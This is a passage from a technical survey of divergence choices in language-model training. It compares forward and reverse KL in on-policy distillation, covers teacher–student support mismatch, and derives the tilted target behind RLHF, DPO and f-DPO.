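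### Why reverse KL depends more on the prefixes

To test sensitivity in finer steps, Piskorz and colleagues blended the two policies that could write the prefixes:

$$\pi_\lambda(v)\;\propto\;\pi_S(v)^{(1+\lambda)/2}\,\pi_T(v)^{(1-\lambda)/2}$$

Here $\pi_S$ is the student and $\pi_T$ the teacher. Setting $\lambda=-1$ gives the teacher's policy and $\lambda=1$ the student's. Values beyond these, up to $\pm 2$, exaggerate the difference between the two policies, within limits that keep the blended output from becoming nonsense. Forward KL stayed above 80% accuracy on Countdown across the whole range, and at the low learning rate its accuracy varied by only 5.2 points. At that rate, reverse KL did well when the blend favoured the student but poorly when it favoured the teacher. At the high rate, reverse KL was unstable at every $\lambda$ and sometimes collapsed.

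The two logit gradients differ in a way that fits these results. The forward-KL gradient always lies between −1 and 1, while the reverse-KL gradient contains the log of the ratio of the two models' probabilities, which has no upper limit. A few prefixes where the teacher gives a tiny probability to a token the student often chooses can therefore dominate a reverse-KL update. If the student chooses evenly between two tokens and the teacher gives one of them a probability of one in a million, the gradient on that token's logit is about 0.5 under forward KL and 3.5 under reverse KL. If the teacher's probability is one in a trillion, the gradient is still about 0.5 under forward KL but 6.9 under reverse KL.

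Piskorz and colleagues prove that if two sources of responses differ by a total variation of $\mathrm{TV}$, their average forward-KL updates differ by at most $2\sqrt2\,B\,\mathrm{TV}$, where $B$ limits how strongly the logits respond to the model's weights. No such bound exists for reverse KL unless the probability ratios are also bounded.

However, the theorem guarantees less than the experiments show. Early in training, the teacher gave the tokens in the student's responses an average probability of about 20%, compared with the student's 80%. Across a hundred tokens, the two models' response distributions would hardly overlap, so the total variation would be close to 1 and the bound would allow very different updates. The theorem also covers only a single update, so it cannot guarantee that two whole training runs end in similar places.

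Reverse KL also does little to teach the student tokens it rarely generates. It mostly corrects tokens that the student generates but to which the teacher assigns low probability, and these are easiest to find in the student's own responses.

The main results held when the loss was estimated from a single sampled token instead of computed over the whole vocabulary. They also held without gradient clipping, which caps the size of each update. Without clipping, reverse KL became much less stable, but forward KL still worked at high learning rates.

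### Where the student's own prefixes helped

On-policy training did help with harder problems. Piskorz and colleagues trained the Countdown students on puzzles with three numbers and tested them on puzzles with four. Students trained on their own prefixes scored 10–15% higher than those trained on the teacher's, under both directions of KL. On three-number puzzles, the source of the prefixes had made little difference under forward KL but a large difference under reverse KL.

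Reinforcement learning on four-number puzzles did not preserve this lead. Some students trained on the teacher's prefixes started near zero and finished with the highest rewards. At the low distillation rate, students trained with reverse KL improved quickly and then collapsed.

The source of the prefixes also affected which habits the student copied. Piskorz and colleagues told a teacher to reason in Spanish and gave it correct worked solutions, while the student saw neither the instruction nor the solutions. Three of the four combinations of KL direction and prefix source taught the student to reason almost entirely in Spanish, but with reverse KL on its own prefixes, the student kept writing in English. After an English prefix, even a teacher told to use Spanish gives some probability to continuing in English, and reverse KL lets the student stay with that option. Each combination had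 a single run, so the result needs repeating.

Most responses in the study were short. The Llama teachers' responses averaged 94–135 tokens, so errors had little time to accumulate. In one experiment on mathematics problems, the teacher's responses averaged 622 tokens, and reverse KL on the student's prefixes did best. But each setting's best checkpoint scored between 53.3% and 59.0%, compared with 53.1% before training, and each setting had only one run. No student in the study had more than 1.5 billion parameters.

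### Stale prefixes and misled teachers

Zhao, Fu and colleagues worked with much larger models. They compared ordinary on-policy distillation with a version in which the student writes all its responses before training starts. The fixed responses gave better results in 14 of 17 student–teacher pairs, with models of 1.5 to 235 billion parameters. They also tried teacher-written responses on two of the pairs, and the student's fixed responses did better on both. This is consistent with Piskorz and colleagues' conclusion that reverse KL works better with the student's prefixes, and suggests that those prefixes need not be regenerated during training.

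The comparison with teacher-written responses isolates the effect of the prefixes less well than Piskorz and colleagues' test does. Zhao, Fu and colleagues scored only the tokens that appeared in each response, so changing who wrote the responses changed both the prefixes and the scored tokens.

The advantage of fixed responses was largest when the two models disagreed most. Zhao, Fu and colleagues measured agreement as the share of the student's 64 most probable next tokens that were also among the teacher's top 64. For a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 student and a 235-billion-parameter teacher, the overlap was 63% and fixed responses finished 13.1 points ahead. For the Nemotron pair, the overlap was 89% and fresh responses finished 0.1 points ahead. Fixed responses also did worse when the student was a base model that could not yet write useful solutions.

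They suspect that the teacher gives poor guidance in text it would never have written. During on-policy training, students that disagree with their teachers tend to write longer responses and correct themselves repeatedly. Allowing longer responses during training hurt a teacher-student pair with low overlap and helped one with higher overlap.

Two other papers examine the teacher's guidance directly. *O²PD* (2026) used a student that solved 73.8% of a set of mathematics problems and a teacher that solved 85.8%. The teacher's accuracy fell when it had to continue a solution the student had started, and it fell further as the student's part grew longer. *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) found that when the student's prefix already contained an error, distillation brought the student closer to the teacher but did not make it more accurate than before training. The paper argues that the method's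 reported successes come mainly from training on correct prefixes.

In an example from Thinking Machines, a student model treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. The teacher, which could solve the problem, gave low probabilities to the phrases where the error began. But it did not penalise the wrong final answer, which was predictable from the preceding text.

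If the useful guidance comes early in a response, the trainer could stop each response early. In *Fast and Effective On-policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) matched full on-policy distillation this way with 2 to 47 times less computation. But when Zhao, Fu and colleagues trained on only the first quarter of their fixed responses, the student learned more slowly and reached a lower final score. The results may differ because fresh responses give the student new openings to learn from as it improves, while a fixed set does not.

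*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) argues for on-policy distillation when the expert's feedback is noisy, but warns that random sampling from the student can produce odd prefixes where that feedback is less useful. In its experiments with deterministic experts, having the student choose its most probable token at each step helped.

The exact divergence may matter very little when training on the student's own prefixes. Lin, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation*, replaced the log-ratio with a reward of +1 when the teacher gave the sampled token a higher probability than the student did, and −1 when it gave a lower one. Across seven student–teacher pairs, average scores stayed within about one point of those for reverse KL. They attribute this to the student repeatedly returning to similar prefixes, which lets it approach the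 right probability in small steps even though the reward doesn't measure how far away it is.

In another test, training still worked with only the tokens that the teacher preferred much more strongly than the student did, which were less than 1.5% of all tokens. It failed when the direction of the updates was reversed on tokens where the models strongly disagreed. The constant rewards in the OPD+ experiments caused the same kind of error, which may be why those runs collapsed.

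### Why the robotics result seems to reverse

Ghasemipour and colleagues credited the success of adversarial imitation to matching states, and found no consistent advantage for either direction of KL. Piskorz and colleagues found that the direction of KL mattered more than the choice of training prefixes. Several differences between the experiments could explain why their findings differ, though some of these explanations have better support than others.

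The amount of data is the best-supported explanation. The robots had four demonstrations to copy, or about 200 state-action pairs. When Piskorz and colleagues trained Llama students on the teacher's prefixes, the students had 4,800 responses, or roughly 450,000 to 650,000 token positions, each with the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. The students had also been trained on a great deal of text before distillation began. In robotics too, cloning mostly beat the adversarial methods when Arulkumaran and Lillrank used about 50,000 state-action pairs.

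The robotics and language-model results disagree less about direction than they seem to. The best reverse-KL setting in Piskorz and colleagues' experiments was about as accurate as forward KL, and Ghasemipour and colleagues had tuned both their methods carefully. The main difference is how easily each direction goes wrong. In robotics, forward KL was more fragile because FAIRL has to estimate an exponential reward from a discriminator. With a language-model teacher, reverse KL is more fragile, because the teacher supplies exact probabilities that give forward KL a bounded gradient. The OPD+ experiments support this explanation, since forward KL with a constant reward collapsed in runs that used FAIRL's formula.

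The chain rule rules out a separate benefit from matching states by forward KL, but it leaves open whether training on the student's own prefixes helps, as DAgger helped the robots. The results on four-number Countdown suggest that this training can help on problems unlike those the student was trained on.

Length could also matter. The robots acted for up to 1,000 steps, about ten times the length of a typical response in Piskorz and colleagues' main experiments, so they had more time to drift. The run with longer mathematics solutions weakly supports this explanation. If scarce data is the main cause, training on the teacher's prefixes should fall behind when the student has only a few dozen responses to learn from, even if they are short. If length is the main cause, it should fall behind on long responses, however many there are.

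## Support mismatch between learner and teacher

A divergence compares probabilities, so it can provide little guidance when one policy takes actions the other never takes. A separate problem in on-policy distillation is that the teacher may make poor predictions on text it would never have generated. Changing the divergence doesn't fix this, because a student that matches those poor predictions perfectly has a divergence of zero.

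### Divergences without overlap

The target is absolutely continuous with respect to the learner if the learner gives nonzero probability to every action the target might take. Ke and colleagues assume this when they define an f-divergence. In their bandit example, policy A violates this condition because it never takes the expert's second action. The violation is most extreme when the learner and the target have no actions in common.

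Suppose an expert always steers at exactly 0 degrees and a learner always steers at some other angle. KL divergence is then infinite in both directions, and so is chi-squared. Jensen–Shannon compares each policy with the average of the two. Each policy's probability is twice the average at any angle that policy chooses, so the divergence is ½ log 2 + ½ log 2 = log 2. Total variation is 1.

| Learner's angle | KL, either direction | Jensen–Shannon | Total variation | KL with added noise | Wasserstein distance |
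|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | infinite | 0.693 | 1 | 50 | 10 |
| 1° | infinite | 0.693 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.1° | infinite | 0.693 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.1 |
| 0° | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without noise, KL, Jensen–Shannon and total variation each have the same value whether the learner is 10 degrees or 0.1 degrees away from the expert, so a learner that improves in small steps gets no sign of progress until it matches the expert exactly. *Wasserstein GAN* (2017) shows this with two parallel lines that move closer together.

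### Perfect discriminators and their remedies

GAIL has the same difficulty. If the expert and learner never take exactly the same action, a discriminator can learn to output 1 for every expert action and 0 for every learner action. The learner's reward, $-\log(1-D)$, is then zero whether it is off by 10 degrees or 0.1 degrees.

GAIL took its discriminator from generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train a generator to produce images that a discriminator cannot tell from real ones. In *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017), Arjovsky and Bottou prove that a perfect discriminator exists when the real and generated images have separate supports. They also froze a partly trained generator and trained a new discriminator against it. The new discriminator sometimes reached 100% accuracy in fewer than 50 steps. *From GAN to WGAN* (2019) reports that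 the generator's gradient shrank by up to five orders of magnitude over 4,000 steps of this discriminator training. A less accurate discriminator may still give higher scores to images that are nearly right than to images that are far off, but its scores are less reliable.

Adding the same random noise to both policies makes their supports overlap. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ ($\sigma=1$ in the table), the KL between steering angles $\theta$ degrees apart is $\theta^2/2\sigma^2$, so it now falls as the learner improves. Noise also hides small differences between the policies, so a trainer can reduce it gradually, as *A Brief Introduction to Generative Models* (2021) describes for GANs.

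Bounding the reward limits how much a single mismatched state can affect training. Ghasemipour and colleagues did so by clipping the discriminator's logit. A bound helps with stability but gives the learner no direction to move in. For example, Jensen–Shannon and total variation are both bounded, but in the table they stay constant until the learner matches the expert.

Integral probability metrics avoid probability ratios altogether. They look for the function whose average differs most between the two distributions:

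$$d_\Phi(P,Q)=\sup_{\phi\in\Phi}\big\{\mathbb{E}_P[\phi]-\mathbb{E}_Q[\phi]\big\}$$

The choice of $\Phi$, the set of permitted functions, determines the metric. For Wasserstein distance, a function may change by at most 1 per unit of distance, and the resulting metric equals the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018) notes that total variation is also an integral probability metric. Its functions can jump between −½ and ½, so it stays at 1. Wasserstein distance can shrink as the learner gets closer because the slope of its functions is limited.

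Wasserstein distance is harder to apply to text because it needs a distance between outcomes. Steering angles can be subtracted to get one, but for words somebody would have to define it, for example by deciding how far "blue" is from "grey".

### Ratios that samples cannot measure

Reverse KL is also hard to estimate from demonstrations. Ke and colleagues' estimator has to learn the function $f'(u)=-1/u=-q/p$, which has no lower limit. If the learner takes an action 10% of the time and the expert takes it one time in a million, the function equals −100,000. A thousand demonstrations would almost certainly not include that action, so the estimator could not distinguish it from one the expert never takes, which would make reverse KL infinite.

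Ke and colleagues warn that learning this function may require exponentially many samples. Probability ratios can become very large over a whole trajectory. If the learner is twice as likely as the expert to take each of 100 actions, the ratio is about $10^{30}$. They reply that training only has to reduce the divergence, not measure it. They suggest adding noise, using integral probability metrics, or penalising behaviour that the expert is known to avoid, such as hitting obstacles.

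A language-model teacher supplies exact probabilities, which removes the estimation problem at any one prefix. However, the student may assign almost no probability to a token that the teacher assigns high probability.

### A token the student never writes

*When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studies an extreme case in which the student, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and the teacher, Qwen3-8B, ended their responses with different special tokens.

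To see why this is hard to correct, suppose the teacher gives its own end token a probability of 0.999999 and the student's token 0.000001, while the student does the reverse. The gradient on the student's logit for the teacher's token is then about −1 under forward KL, −0.00003 under reverse KL, −0.000007 under Jensen–Shannon and −0.000001 under total variation, so only forward KL pushes the student strongly towards the teacher's token.

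The experiment used reverse KL estimated from sampled tokens. The student stopped using its own end token without learning the teacher's, and its responses became long and repetitive. The two models still favoured mostly the same tokens at each prefix, which Zhang, Liao and colleagues call "spurious agreement". The collapse disappeared when they gave both models the same end token or left end tokens out of the loss.

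A mismatch at one token can also disturb learning elsewhere, because every prediction uses the same weights. In one batch, the student's end token accounted for 32% of the measured influence between 200 selected positions. When an update included only one position, the sampled token's probability almost always moved in the direction of its reward, but in ordinary training it did so only about half the time.

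The remedy uses reverse KL by default and switches to forward KL at prefixes where the student gives too little probability to the teacher's preferred tokens. Across three student sizes and two starting points, this raised average mathematics accuracy by 1.4 to 2.5 points over reverse KL alone. Using forward KL at every position did not do better than using it selectively.

### Advice on unfamiliar text

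*Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that a teacher can reward text that has stopped making progress. The student was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the teacher was OpenThinker3-7B, a fine-tuned version of the same model. When the student fell into a repetition loop, the teacher still gave the repeated tokens high probability. The gap between the two models' log-probabilities also varied more later in the response.

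Repetition is easy to predict from a prefix that already repeats itself, so high probability in such text is weak evidence of quality. The KL penalty in RLHF could fail in the same way, since it also uses a reference model to score text that another model wrote.

Fu and colleagues compared the student and teacher over the teacher's 32 most probable tokens instead of only on the single sampled token, rescaling both models' probabilities to add up to 1 within that set. They also used top-p sampling, which restricts the student's sampling to its more probable tokens. In some runs they masked special tokens that the two models handled differently. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

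| Training method | Mathematics only | Mathematics alternating with simulated household tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 28.2% |
| Sampled token | 36.4% | 34.8% |
| Sampled token, with masking | 40.7% | 36.6% |
| Teacher's top 32 tokens | 41.7% | 41.7% |
| Teacher's top 32 tokens, with masking | 41.5% | 38.6% |

The paper's headline gain of 19.8% is relative, from 34.8% to 41.7%. In mathematics-only training, masking alone produced most of the improvement, so a mismatch in special tokens caused much of the original problem.

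An ablation suggests that the choice of prefixes also mattered. On AIME 2024, averaged over 32 attempts, the original method scored 20.4%. Comparing the teacher's top tokens without top-p sampling lowered the score to 17.7%, while combining that comparison with top-p sampling raised it to 23.6%. Comparing more tokens captures more of the teacher's predictions but does not make those predictions better. Top-p sampling helps by keeping the student away from very unlikely prefixes.

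Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, measured how the teacher's usefulness changes with the length of the student's prefix. They took student responses of more than 16,000 tokens, cut them at several points and let the teacher continue. The teacher's continuations were 37 percentage points more accurate than the student's after the first 1,000 tokens, but only 2 points more accurate after 16,000. Very long responses may come disproportionately from problems the student struggled with, so the decline could be smaller on typical responses.

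Limiting responses to 3,000 or 7,000 tokens gave the best results, while runs with limits of 10,000 and 15,000 became unstable. In the 15,000-token run, the student's entropy rose first at the end of its responses, and the rise then spread towards the beginning.

### Why a stronger teacher can fail

Unreliable advice does not explain every failure. Li and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B separately with two teachers that had similar mathematics scores. Training with JustRL-1.5B, which was produced by applying reinforcement learning to the student, closed more than 80% of the gap between student and teacher. Training with a 7-billion-parameter model from the student's family, which scored slightly higher than JustRL, produced no improvement.

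With both teachers, a randomly chosen correct response usually received a higher average reward than a randomly chosen incorrect one (73% of the time with JustRL and 75% with the larger model). Li and colleagues suggest that the larger teacher's token-level signals may partly cancel when combined into an update, but they did not test this directly.

One proposal has two conditions for a student model to learn successfully from a teacher. First, the two should reason in compatible ways, as measured by the overlap between their most probable tokens. In the successful pairing, this overlap rose from 72% to 91% during training. Second, the teacher must have learned something the student has not, which may not be true of a larger model trained on the same data.

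Swapping teacher and student supported the second condition. JustRL, now the student, lost its gains from reinforcement learning when it was distilled from its earlier version. Distillation from the 7-billion-parameter model lowered its score to almost the same level, even though that teacher scored higher than JustRL.

When the student and teacher reason differently, Li and colleagues recommend fine-tuning the student on the teacher's responses before distillation. This improved the final result for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, although the fine-tuned student had seen 200,000 extra responses. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found no such benefit in *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails*. Fine-tuning followed by distillation reached 40.2% and 22.6% in two settings, compared with 42.7% and 22.7% for distillation alone.

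The two results may be compatible. By Li and colleagues' account, the teachers in both of Zhao, Zhao and colleagues' settings had little new to teach the student. Fine-tuning can increase the overlap between two models, but it cannot add knowledge that the teacher lacks.

### Correcting errors or continuing them

*Correcting or Continuing?* examines whether distillation can teach a student to solve problems it currently gets wrong. From 8,000 mathematics problems, Yang, Zhang and colleagues selected 1,034 that the student, Qwen3-1.7B, solved at most 75% of the time, and trained it on 904 of them with Qwen3-4B as the teacher. The student seemed able to do better with the right information, because in a separate sample its accuracy on problems it did not always solve rose by 26.9 points when it was shown worked solutions.

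Distillation lowered accuracy on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 in all five main configurations, while the student's divergence from the teacher kept falling. Three more configurations in a separate codebase also did worse than the untrained student. Eight losses out of eight has a p-value of $0.0078$ if gains and losses are equally likely.

That figure overstates the evidence against on-policy distillation because two of the three additional configurations didn't use it. One rewarded correct answers with no teacher, and the other imitated reference solutions directly. The five main configurations alone give $p=0.063$. Individual results were also very noisy. Three runs of one configuration changed accuracy by −6.7, −20.0 and 0 points, and the untrained student's score varied between 40.0% and 46.7%. On AIME 2025, two distilled students each solved one more problem than before distillation.

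In another test, the same training code raised a 0.5-billion-parameter student's score from 43.6% to 48.2% on 1,319 school mathematics problems, which rules out a general fault in the code. But the student, teacher and problem difficulty all differed from the earlier experiment, so this result does not show that incorrect prefixes caused the earlier failure. The experiments support a warning about training only on hard problems more strongly than they support the claim that students learn to continue their errors.

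*Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) tests how accurately a teacher can continue a student's solution from different points. When the student's original solution was wrong, the teacher's accuracy fell markedly as the prefix got longer. The proposed method therefore trains on the whole response when the student succeeds and only on an early part when it fails.

### What DAgger's guarantee assumes

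These results matter for DAgger's bound, $J(\pi)\le J(\pi_E)+uT\varepsilon$, because $u$ depends on how well the expert can recover. It is the most that one mistake can increase $J$ if the expert then takes over. A human driver can usually steer a car back from the edge of the road, but a language model that solves a problem well from the beginning may be unable to fix someone else's half-finished solution.

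Suppose a wrong final answer has a loss of 1, a response has 1,000 tokens, and the student disagrees with the teacher on one token in a thousand. If the teacher can nearly always recover from a wrong token, so that $u=0.01$, the student's failure rate is at most 1 percentage point above the teacher's. If a single wrong token can leave the teacher unable to recover, then $u=1$ and the bound rises to 100 percentage points, which doesn't rule out the student failing every time.

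Once a response can no longer reach a correct answer, later disagreements with the teacher add no further loss, so in the bound all of the loss comes from the token that made recovery impossible. Distillation should then help mainly by preventing that mistake, which is a reason to concentrate training on the early part of a failed response.

Another approach is to improve the teacher where the student needs help. *Meet Students Where They Are* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train the teacher to finish solutions the student has started, before distillation begins. A trainer can also use more of the teacher's own prefixes. In *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (2026), this raised a 4-billion-parameter student's AIME 2024 score from 28.3% to 36.7%. On search and question-answering tasks, where the teachers remained reliable on the student's prefixes, ordinary on-policy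 distillation did about as well.

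## Which divergence preference tuning minimises

In distillation, a student model copies a teacher. RLHF instead trains a model to increase a reward while staying close to a reference policy. Together, the reward and reference policy define a target distribution, and maximising the RLHF objective is equivalent to copying that distribution.

### The implicit target

For a single prompt, the objective is a sum over responses:

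$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]=-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The second form rewrites the reward as $\beta\log e^{r/\beta}$ and moves it inside the logarithm. The new denominator becomes a probability distribution when divided by its sum, $Z$:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

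Training cannot change $Z$, so maximising $J$ means minimising the reverse KL from the policy to $\pi^*$, the reference "tilted" towards high rewards. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) describes this as updating a belief, with the reference as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

RLHF therefore involves two reverse KLs, the penalty for leaving the reference and the distance to $\pi^*$.

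Suppose the reference gives "blue", "grey" and "black" the probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the reward is 1 for the first two words and 0 for "black". With $\beta=0.5$, the tilt multiplies the first two probabilities by $e^2$, or about 7.39. After rescaling so that all three sum to 1, the target probabilities are 0.547, 0.438 and 0.015.

### Narrow output from a narrow target

Dividing the target probabilities of two responses cancels $Z$:

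$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\exp\left(\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

Two responses that earn the same reward keep the probability ratio they had under the reference. "Blue" and "grey" stay at 5 to 4 for every value of $\beta$, and a correct answer that the reference rarely gives stays rare compared with a correct answer it often gives.

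A small $\beta$ turns even a slight difference in reward into enormous odds. If "grey" scores 0.1 more than "blue", the odds of "grey" over "blue" under the target are about 2 to 1 at $\beta=0.1$ and about 17,600 to 1 at $\beta=0.01$. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, describe 0.001 as a common setting. At that value, if two responses are equally likely under the reference, a reward gap of 0.1 produces odds of roughly $10^{43}$ to 1.

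They conclude that a tuned model's lack of variety can be the correct solution to the problem it was given. Here, even a learner that matched its target perfectly would give nearly the same answer every time. The usual explanation is that reverse KL is mode-seeking, but that tendency matters when the learner falls short of its target.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula, arguing that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse because $\pi^*$ gives every response some probability. The penalty does keep every response in the support, but a response with a probability of $10^{-43}$ will never appear in practice.

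GX-Chen and colleagues tested the equal-reward case by asking Qwen2.5-3B for a random integer, either 1 or 2, and rewarding both equally. With an ordinary KL penalty, all but one of the runs ended up producing only one of the numbers. Most settled on 1, which the model was more likely to produce before training.

This is more collapse than the target implies, because equal rewards should have preserved the original mix of 1s and 2s. The weak penalty may explain the excess. Suppose the target gives 1 a probability of 0.75. A policy that always answers 1 has a reverse KL of $-\log 0.75=0.288$ from that target, so at $\beta=0.001$ it falls short of the best possible objective by only 0.0003. Random variation in training could easily outweigh this difference. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly argues that maximising average reward creates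 the pressure to collapse, and that the KL penalty only opposes it.

The remedy that GX-Chen and colleagues propose, called MARA, changes the rewards and leaves the divergence alone. Among the responses above a quality threshold, it finds the one the reference favours most, $z$. It then gives every response $y$ above the threshold the reward

$$r(z)+\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

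The second term cancels the reference's preference for $z$, so the target gives all the good responses equal probability. On the integer task, many runs then produced 1s and 2s about equally often. On open-ended chat prompts, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with MARA gave 4.1 to 4.6 distinct kinds of answer per prompt, compared with 3.9 to 4.0 for two standard methods. Diversity did not improve on a separate measure based on how similar the answers were in meaning.

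### DPO and the forward direction

DPO is derived from the same optimal policy, so it has the same target. Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment*, argue that DPO approaches this target by minimising the forward KL. Their argument uses a generalised DPO with $K$ responses per prompt.

1. Sample $K$ responses from the reference policy.
2. Use a reward model to give each response a target probability proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$.
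3. Compute the policy's own probabilities for the same responses, proportional to $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$.
4. Minimise the cross-entropy between the two sets.

Weighting samples from the reference by $e^{r/\beta}$ lets them serve as samples from $\pi^*$, so as $K$ grows, the gradient of the loss approaches that of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_\theta)$, a forward KL. Ji and colleagues' method, EXO, compares the two sets of probabilities in the other direction, and its gradient approaches that of the RLHF objective.

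The claim that DPO minimises forward KL applies to an idealised version of DPO, and ordinary DPO meets few of these conditions. It trains on two responses per prompt, which may not come from the reference, and a label that records only which one was preferred. The standard loss also multiplies the log-ratio by $\beta$, so even in the limit, the forward KL applies to a blend of the policy and the reference.

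The direction of the divergence matters only if the model cannot represent $\pi^*$. Ji and colleagues cite a proof that models that generate one token at a time cannot represent every distribution of this tilted form. They also compared the methods on Pythia-2.8B, using GPT-4 to judge the outputs against the human-preferred responses in the dataset. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF.

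| Training signal | Method | Win rate, summaries | Win rate, dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs | DPO | 30.5% | 37.0% |
| Preference pairs | EXO | 55.0% | 51.0% |
| Reward model | DPO, generalised | 41.0% | 49.0% |
| Reward model | EXO | 64.0% | 60.0% |
| Reward model | PPO | 52.0% | 52.0% |

The comparison on preference pairs changes both the divergence and the labels. DPO uses hard labels, but EXO softens them because reverse KL would be infinite against a label that gives the losing response zero probability. The reward-model rows avoid this problem, and EXO still scores highest. But PPO optimises the same reverse KL as EXO and scores 8 to 12 points lower, so part of EXO's advantage must come from being easier to optimise.

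The direction of the KL divergence can also affect individual updates, not just the final policy. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) describes cases in which forward KL raises the log-probabilities of two underrated responses equally, while reverse KL gives a larger increase to the one that is already more likely. In such cases, stopping reverse KL training early could leave the policy narrower than its target.

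### What a different penalty would do

Replacing the KL penalty with another f-divergence changes the target itself. Let $w=\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. This ratio has the learner on top, unlike the $u$ of earlier sections, so here $w\log w$ gives reverse KL and $-\log w$ gives forward KL. The problem is to maximise

$$\sum_y\pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,f(w(y))\qquad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_y\pi(y)=1$$

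Setting the derivative with respect to $\pi(y)$ to zero gives $r(y)-\beta f'(w(y))-\lambda=0$, where $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier for the constraint. If $f'$ is invertible and the solution gives every response some probability,

$$\pi(y)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,(f')^{-1}\!\left(\frac{r(y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right)$$

Subtracting $\lambda$ has the same effect as dividing by $Z$ only for reverse KL, where it gives the tilted target again. The simpler formula that Wang and colleagues present first, with $1/Z$ in front, therefore holds only for reverse KL. The forward-KL solution is $\pi=\beta\pi_{\text{ref}}/(\lambda-r)$, with $\lambda$ above the highest reward.

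The multiplier depends on the response only through its reward. Under any penalty of this kind, two equally rewarded responses therefore keep the probability ratio they had under the reference model, so switching from reverse to forward KL cannot make a rare correct answer as likely as a common one with the same reward.

The choice of divergence does change how strongly the policy responds to differences in reward. For example, if two answers are equally likely under the reference and have rewards of 1 and 0, their probabilities under forward KL at $\beta=0.1$ sum to 1 when $\lambda=1.0525$.

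| $\beta$ | Odds for the better answer, reverse KL | Odds, forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 2.4 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 22,000 to 1 | 20 to 1 |
| 0.01 | $2.7\times10^{43}$ to 1 | 200 to 1 |

Under reverse KL, the odds of the better answer over the worse one grow exponentially with $1/\beta$, while under forward KL they grow roughly in proportion to $1/\beta$. The forward KL penalty keeps probability on bad answers as well as good ones. At $\beta=0.1$ the worse answer still appears 4.8% of the time, compared with 0.005% under reverse KL.

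At $\beta=0.1$, Jensen–Shannon gives odds of about 1.5 billion to 1, which is not between the odds for the two KL divergences, despite its reputation for falling between them. Its curvature at $w=1$ is a quarter of either KL's, so the same $\beta$ gives a weaker penalty. Raising $\beta$ to 0.4 to compensate gives odds of about 440 to 1, which is between the two. Experiments that compare divergences at the same $\beta$ are therefore partly comparing penalty strengths.

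GX-Chen and colleagues show that, except in trivial cases, the gradient of reward minus a forward-KL penalty is not the gradient of a forward KL to any fixed target. A forward-KL penalty therefore need not produce the mode-covering behaviour seen in distillation. In their experiments, neither the forward nor the reverse penalty preserved variety on its own.

### f-DPO

Wang and colleagues used the general solution to extend DPO. Solving it for the reward gives $r=\beta f'(w)+\lambda$, and $\lambda$ cancels, as the prompt-only term does in ordinary DPO. For a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$, the loss becomes

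$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta f'(w(y_c))-\beta f'(w(y_r))\big)\Big]$$

This requires a reference policy that gives every response some probability, and an $f'$ that is invertible and undefined at zero. Chi-squared fails because its $f'$ is finite at zero, so the best policy may give some responses zero probability, which adds a term that does not cancel. Total variation fails because its $f'$ is not invertible.

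Ordinary DPO has the same loss whether the chosen response doubles in probability and the rejected one halves, or the chosen one halves and the rejected one falls to an eighth. In the forward-KL version of DPO, where $f'(w)=-1/w$, the loss at $\beta=0.1$ is 0.621 in the first case and 0.437 in the second. Raising the chosen response's probability can add at most 0.1 to the margin inside $\sigma$, while lowering the rejected one's can add any amount. The forward-KL version therefore favours lowering rejected responses even more strongly than ordinary DPO does, although a smaller reduction is enough to reach a given margin.

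Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on a dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless dialogue. They measured diversity across 25 responses per prompt using Self-BLEU, which measures the overlap between responses, so a lower score means more diversity.

| Penalty | Alignment accuracy | Entropy | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 67.2% | 12.25 | 0.880 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 66.8% | 12.31 | 0.878 |
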